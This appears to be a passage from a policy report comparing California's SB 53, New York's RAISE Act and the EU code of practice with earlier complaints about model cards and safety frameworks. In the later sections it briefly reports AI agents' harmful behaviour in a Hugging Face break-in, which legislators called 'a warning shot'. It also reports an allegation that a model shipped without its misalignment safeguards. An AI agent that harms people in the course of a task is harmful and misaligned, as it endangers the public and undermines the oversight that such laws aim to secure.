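The Legislature gave its reasons in the law itself (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It found that the major developers had made published frameworks an industry best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". It concluded that the state needed mandatory reporting to get "timely and accurate information". The Legislature thus cited poor reporting as a reason for the law, but it named no company. Influence from the Gemini or GPT-4.1 episode is plausible but undocumented.

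Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the concessions to opponents. Lawmakers dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Companies' assessments of models used only internally became confidential. The Senate approved the final version by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that his signing statement called it a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework.

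### What the laws require

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million. The table compares its rules with the complaints of 2024 and 2025.

| Complaint | Rule under SB 53 | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Card published after release (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Report due before or at the same time as release | Exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model |
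| No card (GPT-4.1, Grok 4) | Report for each new or substantially modified frontier model | Developer defines "substantially modified"; smaller models exempt |
| Thin card (Llama 4) | Summaries of catastrophic-risk tests, their results and the role of outside evaluators | No minimum level of detail |
| No framework (six Seoul signatories) | Published framework covering ten topics | Companies below the revenue or computing limit exempt |
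| Weakened framework (OpenAI, Anthropic) | New version and reasons published within 30 days | No ban on weakening |
| Broken framework (xAI's limit on lying) | Duty to comply; up to $1 million per violation | Developer can promise less |

The first rule settles most of the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the law treats a model as deployed once a developer makes it available for others to use, whatever the release is called. Google said it used experimental releases to gather feedback, but a company that relied on the exemption for evaluation would find it hard to argue that this was the main purpose of giving a model to hundreds of millions of people.

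The law does much less to regulate the quality of the documents. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told Bloomberg Law that companies "will be defining their own safety protocols", publishing them, and then following them (*California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition*, 2025). Developers may also withhold trade secrets and security details if they describe and justify what they remove.

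New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In July 2025, when the bill was awaiting the governor's decision, it allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation of the transparency rules and $30 million for later ones, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The figures in the final law may differ. That version of the bill gave companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. It had no equivalent of California's report for each released model, so it would not have dealt with late model cards. The committee's staff thought the bill required independent audits until a business lobbyist told the July hearing that New York's legislators had passed it without them.

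The European Union's code of practice imposes similar duties on the companies that sign it, as Model Republic notes. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. The Act's stricter rules start at a tenth of California's computing threshold, so they cover more models. The EU can also fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest companies, that is far more than the maximum fine in California.

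Web searches found no official statement linking the New York law or the European code to a particular late or weakened document. The EU had adopted the AI Act in 2024, before most of the episodes.

This evidence supports those who argue that the laws were already on their way. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, before Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that bill would have gone much further than SB 53. Critics can argue more convincingly that companies' promises shaped legislation than that publicity about broken promises did. Encode AI's word "codifies" is accurate, because SB 53 turned the frameworks and model cards that companies already published into legal duties. Without those examples, Wiener would have had to invent the requirements, as he largely did in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed.

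### GPT-5.3-Codex and the new law

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex that February was an early chance to see what difference a legal duty makes. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards its framework required, although OpenAI had written in its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards". OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

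Under SB 53, a large developer must comply with its published framework, so if The Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI may have broken the law. The law also bars materially misleading statements about compliance, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exemption would help OpenAI if it honestly found the wording unclear. The duty to comply has no such exemption, although business lobbyists had asked for protection for good-faith mistakes and a chance to correct them. A judge could therefore have to decide what OpenAI's sentence meant, which a year earlier OpenAI would have decided for itself.

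However, the allegation has legal force only if the disputed rule was in the framework that SB 53 covered in February. The law applies to the framework a company publishes to comply with it, which may not be the company's best-known one. OpenAI has since written a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for Californian and European law.

As far as is known, no judge has considered any of this. Only the state's attorney general can sue under the law, and web searches found no public response from that office to the allegation. The office may have made private inquiries, or concluded that the wording was ambiguous. Meanwhile, OpenAI's interpretation has stood, as it would have without the law. The penalty is also not much of a threat. Model Republic compares the $1 million maximum with OpenAI's valuation at the time, which was $730 billion. The maximum is about 0.00014% of that valuation.

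The Hugging Face break-in brought a much stronger response than the Codex dispute. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The state could point to a victim and an event that was easy to understand, while the Codex dispute was about the meaning of a sentence in a policy. Journalists had likewise responded more strongly to Grok's antisemitic posts than to its missing model card.

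The break-in also led three legislators who had just turned voluntary promises into state law to ask for another voluntary commitment. In early September Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, which has a similar law, called on the leading companies to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up. They described the agents' behaviour as "a warning shot to us all", according to the California Senate. They wanted the companies to make an agreement among themselves and have independent experts verify it.

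### Smaller promises

Anthropic's thin Frontier Compliance Framework is the main evidence that legal duties lead companies to promise less. The company had endorsed SB 53, but it kept its detailed promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which remained voluntary. Model Republic argues that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against the legal document, because the company designed that document to be easy to satisfy.

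Anthropic may have had a less cynical reason for keeping two documents. It often revises its voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and lawyers would not want every ambitious or experimental goal in it to become a possible violation. Still, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, the law did not cover the document containing that promise. Even if it had, SB 53 would have required Anthropic only to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which it did anyway.

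Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, defends the law's lack of detail. As Model Republic summarises his view, the technology is changing too fast for legislators to know what the best standards are, so technologists should take the lead. This is close to Karnofsky's case for revising frameworks. Model Republic agrees that politicians should not write technical standards, but objects to leaving the job to the companies that must meet them. It prefers a comparison with American accounting, where an independent board of specialists, rather than the companies themselves, writes the rules under the supervision of a government regulator. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed something similar for AI, in which the government would set the goals and license private bodies to work out the technical methods.

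No such body exists yet. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override the states' AI laws, but it did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks to replace them.
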